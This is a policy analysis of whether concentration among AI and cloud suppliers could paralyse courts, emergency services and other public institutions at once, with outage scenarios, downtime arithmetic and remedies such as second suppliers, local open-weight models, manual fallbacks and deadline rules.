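| Accident at one supplier | Helps | Helps |
| Order against one supplier | Helps, unless the government extends the order | Helps |
| Order against the customer that binds every supplier in the country | Does not help | Helps if that supplier can and will keep serving the customer |
| Attack on one supplier's site | Helps if it uses other sites, out of the attacker's reach | Usually helps |

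A second American supplier did help in the Anthropic case. Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and the Food and Drug Administration's contractor found a replacement for Claude. But all the other American vendors answer to the same government. Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. All three objections come from opponents of the ruling, but the pressure they describe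 would apply to any American supplier the Pentagon chose.

Moving from Microsoft to another American company would have done little for the ICC, because sanctions that bar Microsoft from serving someone also apply to its American competitors.

A rare government order can cause more downtime than frequent accidents. Two AI suppliers that are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons are down at the same time for only about 53 minutes a year. If both are in one country, and its government orders them once in 50 years to cut an institution off for five weeks, that adds an average of almost 17 hours a year, about 19 times as much as the accidents. The 50-year figure is an assumption, and the risk may be far lower for many institutions. A court that only hears disputes between its own country's citizens is less likely to face foreign sanctions than one that investigates foreign leaders.

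A supplier in another country reduces this risk, but it may still depend on chips, cloud services or banks that the order affects. Khan found a Swiss email provider, yet his British bank accounts were blocked after American sanctions. An institution with suppliers in two countries is less likely to lose both at once, but a second government could then order its supplier to cut the institution off.

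## Does concentration in AI inference imply simultaneous institutional paralysis?

Concentration among AI suppliers means that many institutions can lose their models on the same day, whether the cause is an accident or an order. It takes several more steps to get from there to paralysis. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI that most public institutions use rests on a few suppliers, or on parts that those suppliers share.
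2. Some failures stop those suppliers and their substitutes together.
3. Institutions use AI for functions that cannot wait.
4. People cannot take over those functions fast enough.
5. The outage lasts longer than the functions can wait.

If all five hold, several institutions are paralysed at once.

Financial regulators have come closest to making this argument officially. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 describes a scenario in which banks rely heavily on outside companies' AI models to serve customers. A widespread outage of one or several key models could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments. The Bank cites the CrowdStrike failure to show how disruptive such events can be. But its scenario assumes this heavy reliance, which is roughly the claim in premises 3 and 4 that still needs proof.

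The premises also have to be true of the same institutions. Suppose a failure hits suppliers that serve 80 institutions, of which 20 use AI for something urgent and 20 could not do their AI's work by hand. If the two traits are unrelated, about five institutions have both and stop. If the same 20 institutions have both traits, all 20 stop. A shortage of money could lead an institution to give urgent work to AI and also cut the staff who could do it by hand, although managers may be more careful with urgent work than with other work.

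### Shared suppliers

Nobody seems to have counted which AI models courts, police forces and councils use, so the best figures come from British finance. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a survey in which firms named their main suppliers. The top three model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage.

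One could object that 44% leaves more than half the answers to other companies. Institutions can also run open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, on their own machines. The Financial Stability Board agrees that this can reduce dependence, especially with small models that need little computing power.

However, an institution that downloads an open model may still run it in a rented cloud region. Closed models were also more widely used in 2025, and the companies that sell them increasingly own several layers of the supply chain. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that an industry group surveyed its own professional network and found concentration mainly in models and computing power, with few alternatives. A survey of contacts is weak evidence, but its findings agree with the official figures.

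Premise 1 is established if the shared parts include the big clouds, because nearly all British public bodies already pay for those clouds or for software that runs on them. The narrower claim, that a few model companies supply most public institutions, is only partly supported. But including the clouds makes the next premise harder to establish, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run many regions and only an extraordinary event would stop all three.

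### Failures that reach the substitutes

The closest thing to a test came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together for 93 minutes. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The outages were partial, and some people were probably getting answers throughout. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's routing error kept some users out for 34 minutes and that a second period of errors followed later.

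No known failure has stopped every major model at once. Google did not confirm a Gemini outage that morning, so an office with Gemini as its second supplier might have kept working.

That is a good objection to the claim that everything could fail at once, but premise 2 requires less. An institution stops working when it loses the suppliers it is permitted to use and has connected to its systems, and there may be only two of those. As CircleID points out, it makes little difference to such an institution whether the failures share a cause. The loss of service can also be deliberate. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns in its summary of the Bank of England's work on frontier AI that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Several American court portals went offline as a precaution in November 2026.

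The premise is therefore partly supported. Two or three suppliers can fail together for an hour or two, but a day-long failure of all of them is conjecture. It is also unclear how many institutions have a usable substitute, since the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that even financial authorities examine in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services.

### Urgent work

The best-known case against premise 3 is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods. A court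 can run a simple formula of that kind on its own computer, so an outage at OpenAI would not affect it.

Their example of why institutions should be careful is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often a sign that the doctor had spotted the infection.

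This objection is weak because it is dated. The essay appeared in April 2025, and its figures on AI use are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. US federal agencies' lists of AI uses have since grown by at least 69% in a single year. In British finance, third-party AI has reached 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This can't be combined with the 2024 figure, when firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, to show a trend, because the first is a share of important systems and the second a share of AI uses.

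A system can also use AI without depending on it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms' use of generative AI in critical functions still appeared limited. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, in ways that would present systemic risk (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026; Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

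People outside the institutions may also grow dependent on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often ask chatbots for help with tax and welfare rules because governments are slow to offer such a service themselves. During an AI outage, a benefits office might run normally while an applicant whose deadline is that day cannot work out how to fill in the form.

The evidence partly supports Premise 3. Police, courts and threat analysts use AI in urgent work, but there is no public evidence that any urgent public function would stop without it.

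### People as the fallback

In the CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft outages, most institutions kept their urgent functions going with people, paper and telephones. They may be able to do the same when AI fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs, in which case institutions would still have staff who understand the work.

Staff who understand the work may still have too much of it to do by hand. According to the Bank of England's minutes, the consortium's members also observed that keeping a human in the loop may not be practical everywhere.

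Skills may also disappear before AI has taken over a job. Once people expect a machine to do a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A court that expects to automate its filing desk in three years might stop training clerks now. If the software then arrives late or works badly, the court will have fewer trained clerks to fall back on.

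Premise 4 is conjectural for now. The evidence on fading skills is mixed, and there is no documented case of a public institution that lost its AI and could not perform an urgent function by hand. But governments can make this premise true more quickly than the others, by cutting the staff who could do the work by hand in a single budget.

### How long each function can wait

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the function, and the law often sets the time limit. The NHS standard in England is for ambulances to reach the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average. California's Family Code requires judges to decide a request for a temporary protection order on the day it arrives, or on the next court day if it arrives too late for a proper review. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a judge must normally review the grounds for an arrest without a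 warrant within 48 hours, weekends included. Federal food stamp regulations give states seven days to provide benefits to applicants with almost no money. The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure normally give the loser of a federal civil case 30 days to file an appeal.

| Function | How long it can wait | Source of the limit | Past outages that lasted longer | Would a day without the function defeat it? |
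|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 7 minutes on average | NHS ambulance standard | All the main ones, including the 93-minute AI overlap | Yes |
| Protection order | Same day, or next court day | California Family Code | AWS (about 15 hours), Microsoft 365 (almost 18 hours) | Yes, for most requests |
| Custody hearing | 48 hours from arrest | *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* | CrowdStrike, where repairs took days | For people with less than a day left |
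| Urgent benefit payment | 7 days | Federal food stamp regulations | South Korean data centre fire (weeks) | Only for applications already near the limit |
| Civil appeal | 30 days | Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure | Order against Anthropic (about five weeks at some agencies) | No |

Most of the outages in the table did not involve AI. OpenAI's longest explained failure of 2026 lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes, which is long enough to disable an emergency call centre that relied on it, and perhaps to keep a court from issuing a protection order that day if the request came in the afternoon. No accident has yet stopped AI for two days.

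The time left when the outage begins matters more than the full limit. A court that normally holds custody hearings 36 hours after arrest has only 12 hours left before the 48-hour limit. The appeal deadline is less strict than it looks, because the federal rules extend it if the clerk's office is inaccessible on the last day.

So premise 5 is established for functions that can be delayed only minutes, partly supported for those due the same day, and conjectural for those that only a longer accident would disrupt.

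### A day without hosted models in December 2026

In a hypothetical outage, every AI model that runs on a supplier's machines stops responding at 9 a.m. Washington time on Tuesday 15 December 2026 and comes back 24 hours later. Email, telephones, databases and the few models that institutions run on their own machines keep working.

Emergency operators still answer calls and send crews, so the most dangerous effect of an AI outage would probably be indirect. If a call centre uses AI to answer its non-emergency line, an outage would send those callers to the people who also take emergency calls. A centre with few spare staff could fall behind within minutes, and it could not count on passing calls to a neighbouring centre, which may have the same problem.

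Courts open as usual. Lawyers who had planned to draft a motion with AI that afternoon write it themselves or ask for another day. Judges, police officers and benefits staff go back to slower methods, and most of their work can wait.

Some evidence supports this forecast. When US civilian agencies lost access to Claude in February 2026, some for about five weeks, no missed statutory deadline became public. Those agencies could switch to another company's model, which nobody could do in the imagined Tuesday scenario, but they also had to manage without Claude for far longer than a day.

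The outage would therefore disrupt almost every institution but paralyze very few, if any. It would probably harm public institutions less than the loss of Microsoft 365 did in November. The main uncertainty is which tasks have come to depend on AI without senior managers noticing, as an accounting firm's staff once came to depend on a program for depreciation. Across thousands of institutions, a few such hidden dependencies are likely. They would amount to simultaneous paralysis only if several involved functions that cannot wait a day.

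The outage could also last longer than planned if the suppliers' engineers normally use their own models to find faults, because they would have to diagnose the failure without those models.

### The same day after the staff have gone

The next example moves the outage to a later year, when AI does most casework and institutions have cut their staff to match. The figures below are for an invented city where people can still do a third of the work by hand, and where staff are assumed to always choose the cases they can still finish in time.

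| Function | Work that arrives in 24 hours | What staff can do by hand | Cases that miss the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 2,400 | 800 | At least 1,600 |
| Protection orders due that day | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Custody hearings, normally 36 hours after arrest | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| Urgent food benefits, normally decided on day 5 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Civil appeals | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Half of the 90 custody hearings fall due in the first 12 hours of the outage, and those 45 people will pass the 48-hour limit before the models return unless staff conduct their hearings by hand. Staff can conduct only 30, which leaves 15 people in custody beyond the limit. If the court normally held hearings 24 hours after arrest, it would have another 24 hours before the limit, and nobody would need to be kept in custody beyond it.

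Even 15 is an optimistic estimate, because a hearing needs work from several institutions. Suppose the police, the prosecutor, the defence lawyers and the court can each prepare a third of the files. If all four work on the same 30 files, 30 hearings can go ahead, but if each picks its third at random, a file has only a one in 81 chance of being ready at all four, and about one hearing can take place that day. If only the court failed, it would not face this problem, because the other three would send it complete files.

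The argument succeeds in this city because the emergency service and the court are both paralysed, although the benefits office and the appeals court are only disrupted. Staffing determines whether an outage paralyses an institution, while concentration determines whether others are paralysed at the same time. If each institution had the same reduced staff but its own unrelated supplier, each would still be paralysed when its supplier failed, but usually on a different day.

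Forecasts differ on how soon a real city could look like this. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, urgent public work would be among the last to change. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect strong pressure to adopt AI, because it works around the clock and may cost less than officials in the long run, and because a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals. In June 2026, some members of the industry consortium also thought that AI progress had accelerated significantly, and the group stressed the need to re-examine earlier assumptions about the speed of change.

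A whole city seems unlikely to reach this position within a few years. A single office could get there much sooner, because it needs only one contract and one round of job cuts. If a hundred offices make that choice separately, the city can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should.

### Would power go unchecked?

A larger fear is that a government could do as it liked while courts, legislatures and the press were unable to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) is mainly about a different risk, that institutions will keep working without people. It argues that states have served human needs partly because they need human labour. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that treats them too badly risks losing their support. If AI replaces them, both restraints weaken. A day-long outage would stop the AI but would not bring back the officers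 it replaced.

The state, the economy and culture can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Relying on one system to correct another can also shift the problem. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people are protected from poverty but lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. These effects develop over years and have little bearing on whether many institutions could be paralysed on the same day.

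The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is closer to the fear about outages. It holds that AI slowly wears down political and economic systems until some event triggers a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines both accounts critically, describes this erosion as a loss of resilience. A long outage could be the trigger, but most of the damage would have happened before it.

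Sceptics can point out that checks on power usually take months. A judge blocked President Trump's order against Anthropic after a month and ruled it unlawful after six. A one-day failure of every AI model in that period would almost certainly not have changed the outcome. A government also loses its own tools in a general outage. In November 2026, government lawyers were among those who asked a court for more time.

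But some acts are over before a slow check can begin. On 15 March 2025, two planes carrying Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador took off while a federal judge in Washington was considering whether to stop the deportations. That evening the judge ordered the government to turn the planes around, but they flew on, and the men spent about four months in the prison. If the men's lawyers had been unable to reach the court that day, there would have been no order. But the order did not bring the men back even though the court's systems were working, so an outage is only one way such a check can fail.

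Elections have similar moments. If voting machines break down in the morning, a judge can keep the polls open late, but only if somebody asks in time. A recount or lawsuit can correct some mistakes afterwards, but it can't easily restore the votes of people who went home without voting.

In December 2026, a judge could still hear either kind of case without AI, but the people who bring them would work more slowly. Even an outage that affected everyone could favour the side with more staff. Suppose three lawyers at a charity can prepare 12 emergency applications a day with AI and four without it. A government department with 200 lawyers would also slow down, but it could move people from less urgent work.

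An outage also doesn't always affect everyone equally. A government that orders one can exempt itself, and an attacker can time one for the day of a vote. Accidental outages can be uneven too. When Claude failed in June 2026, the separate service for US government users reportedly stayed up. If that happened on the day of a mass deportation, officials could keep using AI to prepare their lists while the lawyers trying to stop the deportation worked by hand.

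The claim that power would go unchecked during a day-long AI outage is therefore too broad today. It is plausible for a few acts that take hours and are hard to reverse, particularly if the people planning them also cause the outage. Even then, someone trying to keep a court from intervening in December 2026 would achieve more by cutting off its email and telephones than its AI. That would change in the invented city, where the court could hear only a third of its urgent cases by hand, so an accidental outage would be enough.

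## Ways to stop institutions failing together

Some remedies can make institutions fail together less often by changing their software, data centres or contracts. Others can reduce the harm when institutions do fail together, through staff, paper procedures and flexible deadlines. Nearly every remedy also creates a new dependency that institutions share, and some reduce each institution's downtime without stopping them from failing together.

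### Staged rollout and hurried patches

A staged rollout keeps a defective change from reaching every customer at once, provided the first group of machines is large enough to reveal the defect. If a defect crashes a fraction *p* of machines, a first group of *n* machines will include at least one crash with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a defect that crashes one machine in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A group of any size will miss a defect triggered only by conditions that don't occur during the rollout, such as the heavy traffic that brought down Microsoft's gateways.

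A staged rollout protects more institutions if someone halts it soon after the first sites report problems. In 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs began to replace its medical records system one hospital at a time. At the first hospital, in Spokane, the new system sent thousands of doctors' orders to a queue that staff did not know about, and the department's inspector general later reported 149 cases of harm to patients. The department converted four more medical centres before it halted the programme in 2023. Staging still protected most of its 170 or so medical centres, but an earlier halt would have protected some or all of those four.

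The main drawback of staging updates is the delay, which attackers can use. In October 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind almost 70% of websites. *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the security company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw within two hours of the announcement. A two-day rollout would have left most sites exposed during that time. On 22 October, the British government had 32 services offline and four partly unavailable, largely as a precaution while it installed fixes. A flaw in shared software can therefore stop many services together even if nobody breaks in and every patch works.

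Suppliers also have more to patch. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security warns in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

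The evidence from November that hurried patches cause outages is thin, although the idea is plausible. US officials attributed that month's failures at banks, airlines and other institutions to separate episodes of maintenance and technical change, a broader explanation than security patches. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the nationwide halt to US flights on 13 November followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's outage came from a change it had released over several weeks in the summer. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the failures.

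Suppliers don't have to rush every patch. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. A supplier could send out fixes for the most dangerous flaws within hours and release the rest in stages, although it will sometimes misjudge which flaws attackers will use. Institutions can help by updating on different days from their neighbours, so that a bad patch does not reach a court and its local police force on the same day.

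### Regions that can run alone

A cloud region can run independently if it has its own data copy, permission records and control plane. An institution that uses two such regions no longer depends on one building, one power supply or a distant control plane like the one in Virginia. A faulty change can still stop both regions at once unless the supplier updates them at different times.

Spare machines account for much of the cost of running a service in several regions. If a service uses *n* regions and must survive the loss of one, the others must be able to carry the whole load, so the service needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times its normal capacity. That is 2 times for two regions, 1.5 times for three and about 1.33 times for four.

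Estonia has gone further and put its second site in another country. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of its most important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, which it calls a data embassy because the site has legal protections like those of an embassy. The copies should survive a fire like the one in Daejeon, or an invasion of Estonia. But with automatic copying, an accidental deletion in Tallinn can erase the Luxembourg copy too, so a state also needs older copies that no running program can change.

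Regions also need to be able to refuse traffic. A strict limit on redirected traffic could have kept some of Microsoft's regions working in November, but people in the first regions to fail would have lost email sooner.

### A second supplier

An institution can keep a second supplier in reserve, or neighbouring institutions can each choose a different supplier. Suppose ten courts can buy email from either a large supplier that is down 0.1% of the time or a smaller one that is down 0.5% of the time, and the two fail independently.

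| Arrangement | Average downtime per court, per year | All ten courts down together |
|---|---|---|
| All use the large supplier | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Five use each supplier | 26 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| All use the large supplier, with the small one in reserve | 2.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| The same, but a shared switching program fails one time in five | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |

Dividing the courts between the suppliers triples their average downtime but almost eliminates the time when all ten are down. This is worthwhile only if the working courts can take urgent cases from the others. If they lack the legal power to do so, or cannot see the files, people in the affected counties gain little and the average court is down for another 17 hours a year. A reserve supplier does better on both measures, but courts that all use the same program to switch suppliers are still down together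 whenever it fails.

Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Public bodies more often use different suppliers for different jobs. The House of Commons Commission, in its answer to the UK Parliament about the November outage, said that not all of Parliament's digital services rely on Microsoft. Using different suppliers in this way limits how much fails at once, but it doesn't provide members with backup email.

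The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025, including those of its courts and police. It estimated a one-off cost of about €9 million and licence savings of more than €15 million in 2026. The state's email no longer depends on Microsoft's gateways, so Germany as a whole is less likely to lose all its public email at once. However, the state's courts and police still share a mail system and could lose it together.

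Running two systems side by side takes more people than replacing one with another, because each supplier needs a contract, security checks and staff who know its products. The Crown Commercial Service, which buys on behalf of the British public sector, had 120 people focused on digital commercial work, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025). A small council is unlikely to have even one person to spare, so it would probably do better with a simple reserve, such as a few mailboxes elsewhere for urgent requests.

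### The dispute over software monoculture

The argument for software diversity predates cloud computing. In 2003, after several worms had spread through Windows computers, Daniel Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that when nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw lets an attacker reach nearly all of them, and each infected machine can attack the others. They added that Microsoft's tight integration of its products kept customers from leaving, so the market would not correct the problem. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. CCIA, the trade association that later criticised the Anthropic ruling, published the paper. Its members at the time included Microsoft's competitors.

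Critics replied that a large supplier can afford better engineers and faster repairs, and that two systems double the work of maintenance. Running two systems also gives attackers more places to get in. If each system has a 2% chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in is nearly 4%. That is especially bad if both systems hold the same confidential records, because either break-in exposes all of them. But an attacker has to disable both systems to stop the institution's work, and the chance that both are broken into during the year is only 0.04% if the break-ins are independent.

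These objections are strong against a court that runs two full systems, but weaker when a court and a police force each run one system from different suppliers, because neither has twice as much to maintain or defend. This arrangement could meet Geer and colleagues' limit if each institution standardised internally and the government monitored the overall mix of suppliers. But the court and the police force would still have to exchange files, and some institutions would end up with a less reliable supplier.

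Different suppliers may also make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. More than 1,000 cases caused at least two versions to fail, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Separate development reduced common failures but did not eliminate them, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Rival AI models may be even more alike if their makers train them on much of the same text.

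The recent outages partly support Geer and colleagues. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed only Windows machines, so a dispatch centre with a few Macs could have kept those running. Macs would not have helped in November 2026, because the failure was on Microsoft's servers. A modern limit would have to cover email, identity services and clouds as well as operating systems.

### Reserved capacity for public bodies

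When one AI provider fails, its customers may overload the others. Public bodies could still get answers if those other providers had reserved machines for them. Cloud companies already sell reserved capacity for AI models. It keeps competition for machines from making institutions fail together, but the customer pays for the capacity even when it isn't being used.

Priority is cheaper, because the provider can use the machines for other customers until a public body needs them. The US Government Emergency Telecommunications Service has put officials' calls ahead of others on crowded telephone networks since the 1990s. In the earlier example of three AI providers, suppose that public bodies make up 5% of demand at each. If the largest provider failed, its public customers would need only 2.5 of the ten spare units at the other two. But if hospitals, banks, airlines and power companies also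 had priority, and the whole group made up 40% of demand, it would need 20 units and priority would no longer be enough.

Neither arrangement protects against a fault in the model or in the login service. Claude for Government runs on separate machines but had errors at the same time as the public service in February 2026. Reserved machines also don't help if their provider fails, so an agency has to reserve them at a second provider and test its prompts there beforehand.

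### Open-weight models on an institution's own machines

A court that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it when every hosted model is down, and no supplier can withdraw the copy. The court still needs power, a working network and probably its usual login service.

Memory largely determines what hardware a model needs. The memory its weights take up, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 21 billion weights, stored mostly at about four bits each, and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger has about 117 billion and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at four bits each needs about 500 gigabytes. That takes at least seven such chips,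 and in practice a server with eight, which costs several hundred thousand dollars.

A model that fits on a good laptop can sort emails, summarise short documents and draft routine letters. One that fits on a single data-centre chip can also summarise a long case file and answer questions about it. The largest open-weight models can carry out multi-step tasks and are good enough for most office work, though the best hosted models are still better at difficult problems.

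One machine may be enough for a large office. The benefits office in the earlier example had AI decide 800 cases a day. If each file is 60 pages, or about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the model has to read 32 million tokens a day, or about 1,100 a second over eight hours. One data-centre chip can read several thousand tokens a second if the model is the right size. The office would want a second machine in case the first broke, and it would need someone who could repair them.

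In-house engineers at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, built a machine-learning program that finds names in judgments so that the court can remove them before publication. This task is much narrower than deciding benefit claims, but narrow tasks are a good place to start because a small model can do them and staff can check the result.

Local models can still fail together. If a hundred offices download the same one, they share any weakness in its answers. If they also use the same inference software, a security flaw could force all of them offline, as the PHP flaw did with British government services. An office that rarely uses its local model may also discover during an outage that nobody has connected it to the current case system. Using the model for some routine work every week would make that less likely.

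### Paper, telephones and trained staff

Manual fallbacks that do not depend on whatever has failed reduce the harm from a shared failure, but they do not prevent it. Many hospitals, for example, keep a few computers with a recent copy of patients' records that staff can read but not change. If those computers run the same security software as the rest, one bad update can crash them too.

Institutions should also check what their telephones depend on. An office that makes calls through Microsoft Teams may lose both email and telephones if Microsoft's services fail. British telephone companies plan to close the analogue network at the end of January 2027 and carry landline calls over the internet instead. An ordinary landline will then need mains power and a working broadband connection, so offices that rely on one in an emergency should also have a mobile phone on a separate network, or a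 radio.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, but brought it back in 2015 because satellite navigation might fail or be attacked. An office could similarly maintain its manual skills by having every officer decide a few cases without AI. If 20 officers did this for two hours four times a year, it would take 160 hours, about a tenth of one full-time job, and they would still decide some cases in that time.

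Drills are most useful when several institutions take part. In the invented city, custody hearings fell through when the police, prosecutor, defence lawyers and court chose different files. A written rule to start with the earliest arrest would solve most of that problem at almost no cost. The institutions could practise using the rule on paper with old files, so that the drill does not delay real hearings.

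Extra staff are more expensive. A government could keep a list of recently retired clerks and benefits officers and pay them for a few days of practice each year. They could help in an outage that lasted days, but not one that stopped emergency calls for an hour. If ten offices each plan to borrow the same 50 people, they will get only five each if they all fail together.

### Deadlines that move when systems fail

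Extending deadlines when a system fails can limit an outage to disrupting a court rather than paralyzing it, because a court that acts a day later is still within the time the law requires. This remedy costs little and works whatever caused the outage. The judiciary used it when the attack on its contractor stopped bankruptcy notices in October 2026.

Before an outage happens, legislators need to write a rule that automatically extends deadlines when filing is impossible, because judges cannot always extend them out of sympathy. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge had mistakenly given a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days but after the legal deadline, and the US Supreme Court held that no court could hear the appeal.

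Some deadlines should stay fixed during an outage. If a state gives its courts an extra day to review an arrest, the detained person spends that day in custody, and the government could benefit from its own failure. Legislators could instead require release when the time runs out, except in defined cases such as a serious threat to someone else. A court could also keep an existing protection order in force until a judge can hear an application to renew it. That doesn't help a first-time applicant, who still needs a judge that day.

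### Which suppliers regulators supervise

A single court has little chance of making Microsoft or Amazon change its engineering, but a regulator may be able to. The strongest rules so far protect banks.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Courts, police and legislatures | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | In force since January 2025 | Not covered | Only if designated for services to finance |
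| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Largely exempt, though states may go further | No category of their own, but clouds and data centres are covered |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers designated | Not covered | No company that mainly develops AI models designated |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still in Parliament | Not among the sectors in the original Bill | Clouds and data centres covered, with rules on AI incidents to follow |
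| US federal security rules | In force for executive agencies | Federal police covered, but not courts, Congress or local police | Covered when they sell cloud services to agencies |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes financial firms assess how much they depend on each technology supplier and plan how to leave it. European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 for this oversight, including Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

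Britain's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury designated Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle from 13 July 2026, and on 17 November added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. These suppliers must provide regular assurance to regulators, test their resilience and report major incidents, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*. Regulators can gather information, make rules and enforce them, but only for services that matter to the whole financial sector, as the government explains in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

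Courts may benefit indirectly, since any improvement AWS makes to a region's reliability for banks also helps a court with files there. But the regulators can't require a test of what would happen to protection orders, or ask Microsoft how many police forces depend on one gateway. Microsoft's designation did not prevent the November outage, but this is weak evidence against the regime. It was only four months old, and it began in the same month that Microsoft started to release the defective change.

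The UK could designate AI companies next. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers considered critical to the financial sector. After the first designations, the committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). This would still protect courts only incidentally, because the regime is meant to protect the financial sector.

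Some laws apply outside finance. The EU's NIS2 directive covers hospitals, cloud companies and central government, but exempts courts, parliaments and public bodies that work in law enforcement. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen rules that already cover hospitals and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. The Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

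The Bill would require a supplier to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The supplier would then have to tell customers likely to have been affected, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That notice could come more than three days after the supplier became aware of the incident, too late to help a court decide whether to switch to paper. An emailed notice might not reach a court whose email was still down. The notice would be more useful afterwards, when the court had to look for missing requests.

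Ministers have proposed other changes to the Bill. An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In August the government also raised the possibility of banning purchases from risky suppliers, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*. A ban could prevent sabotage or spying, but it could also leave public bodies with fewer suppliers, making simultaneous failures more likely.

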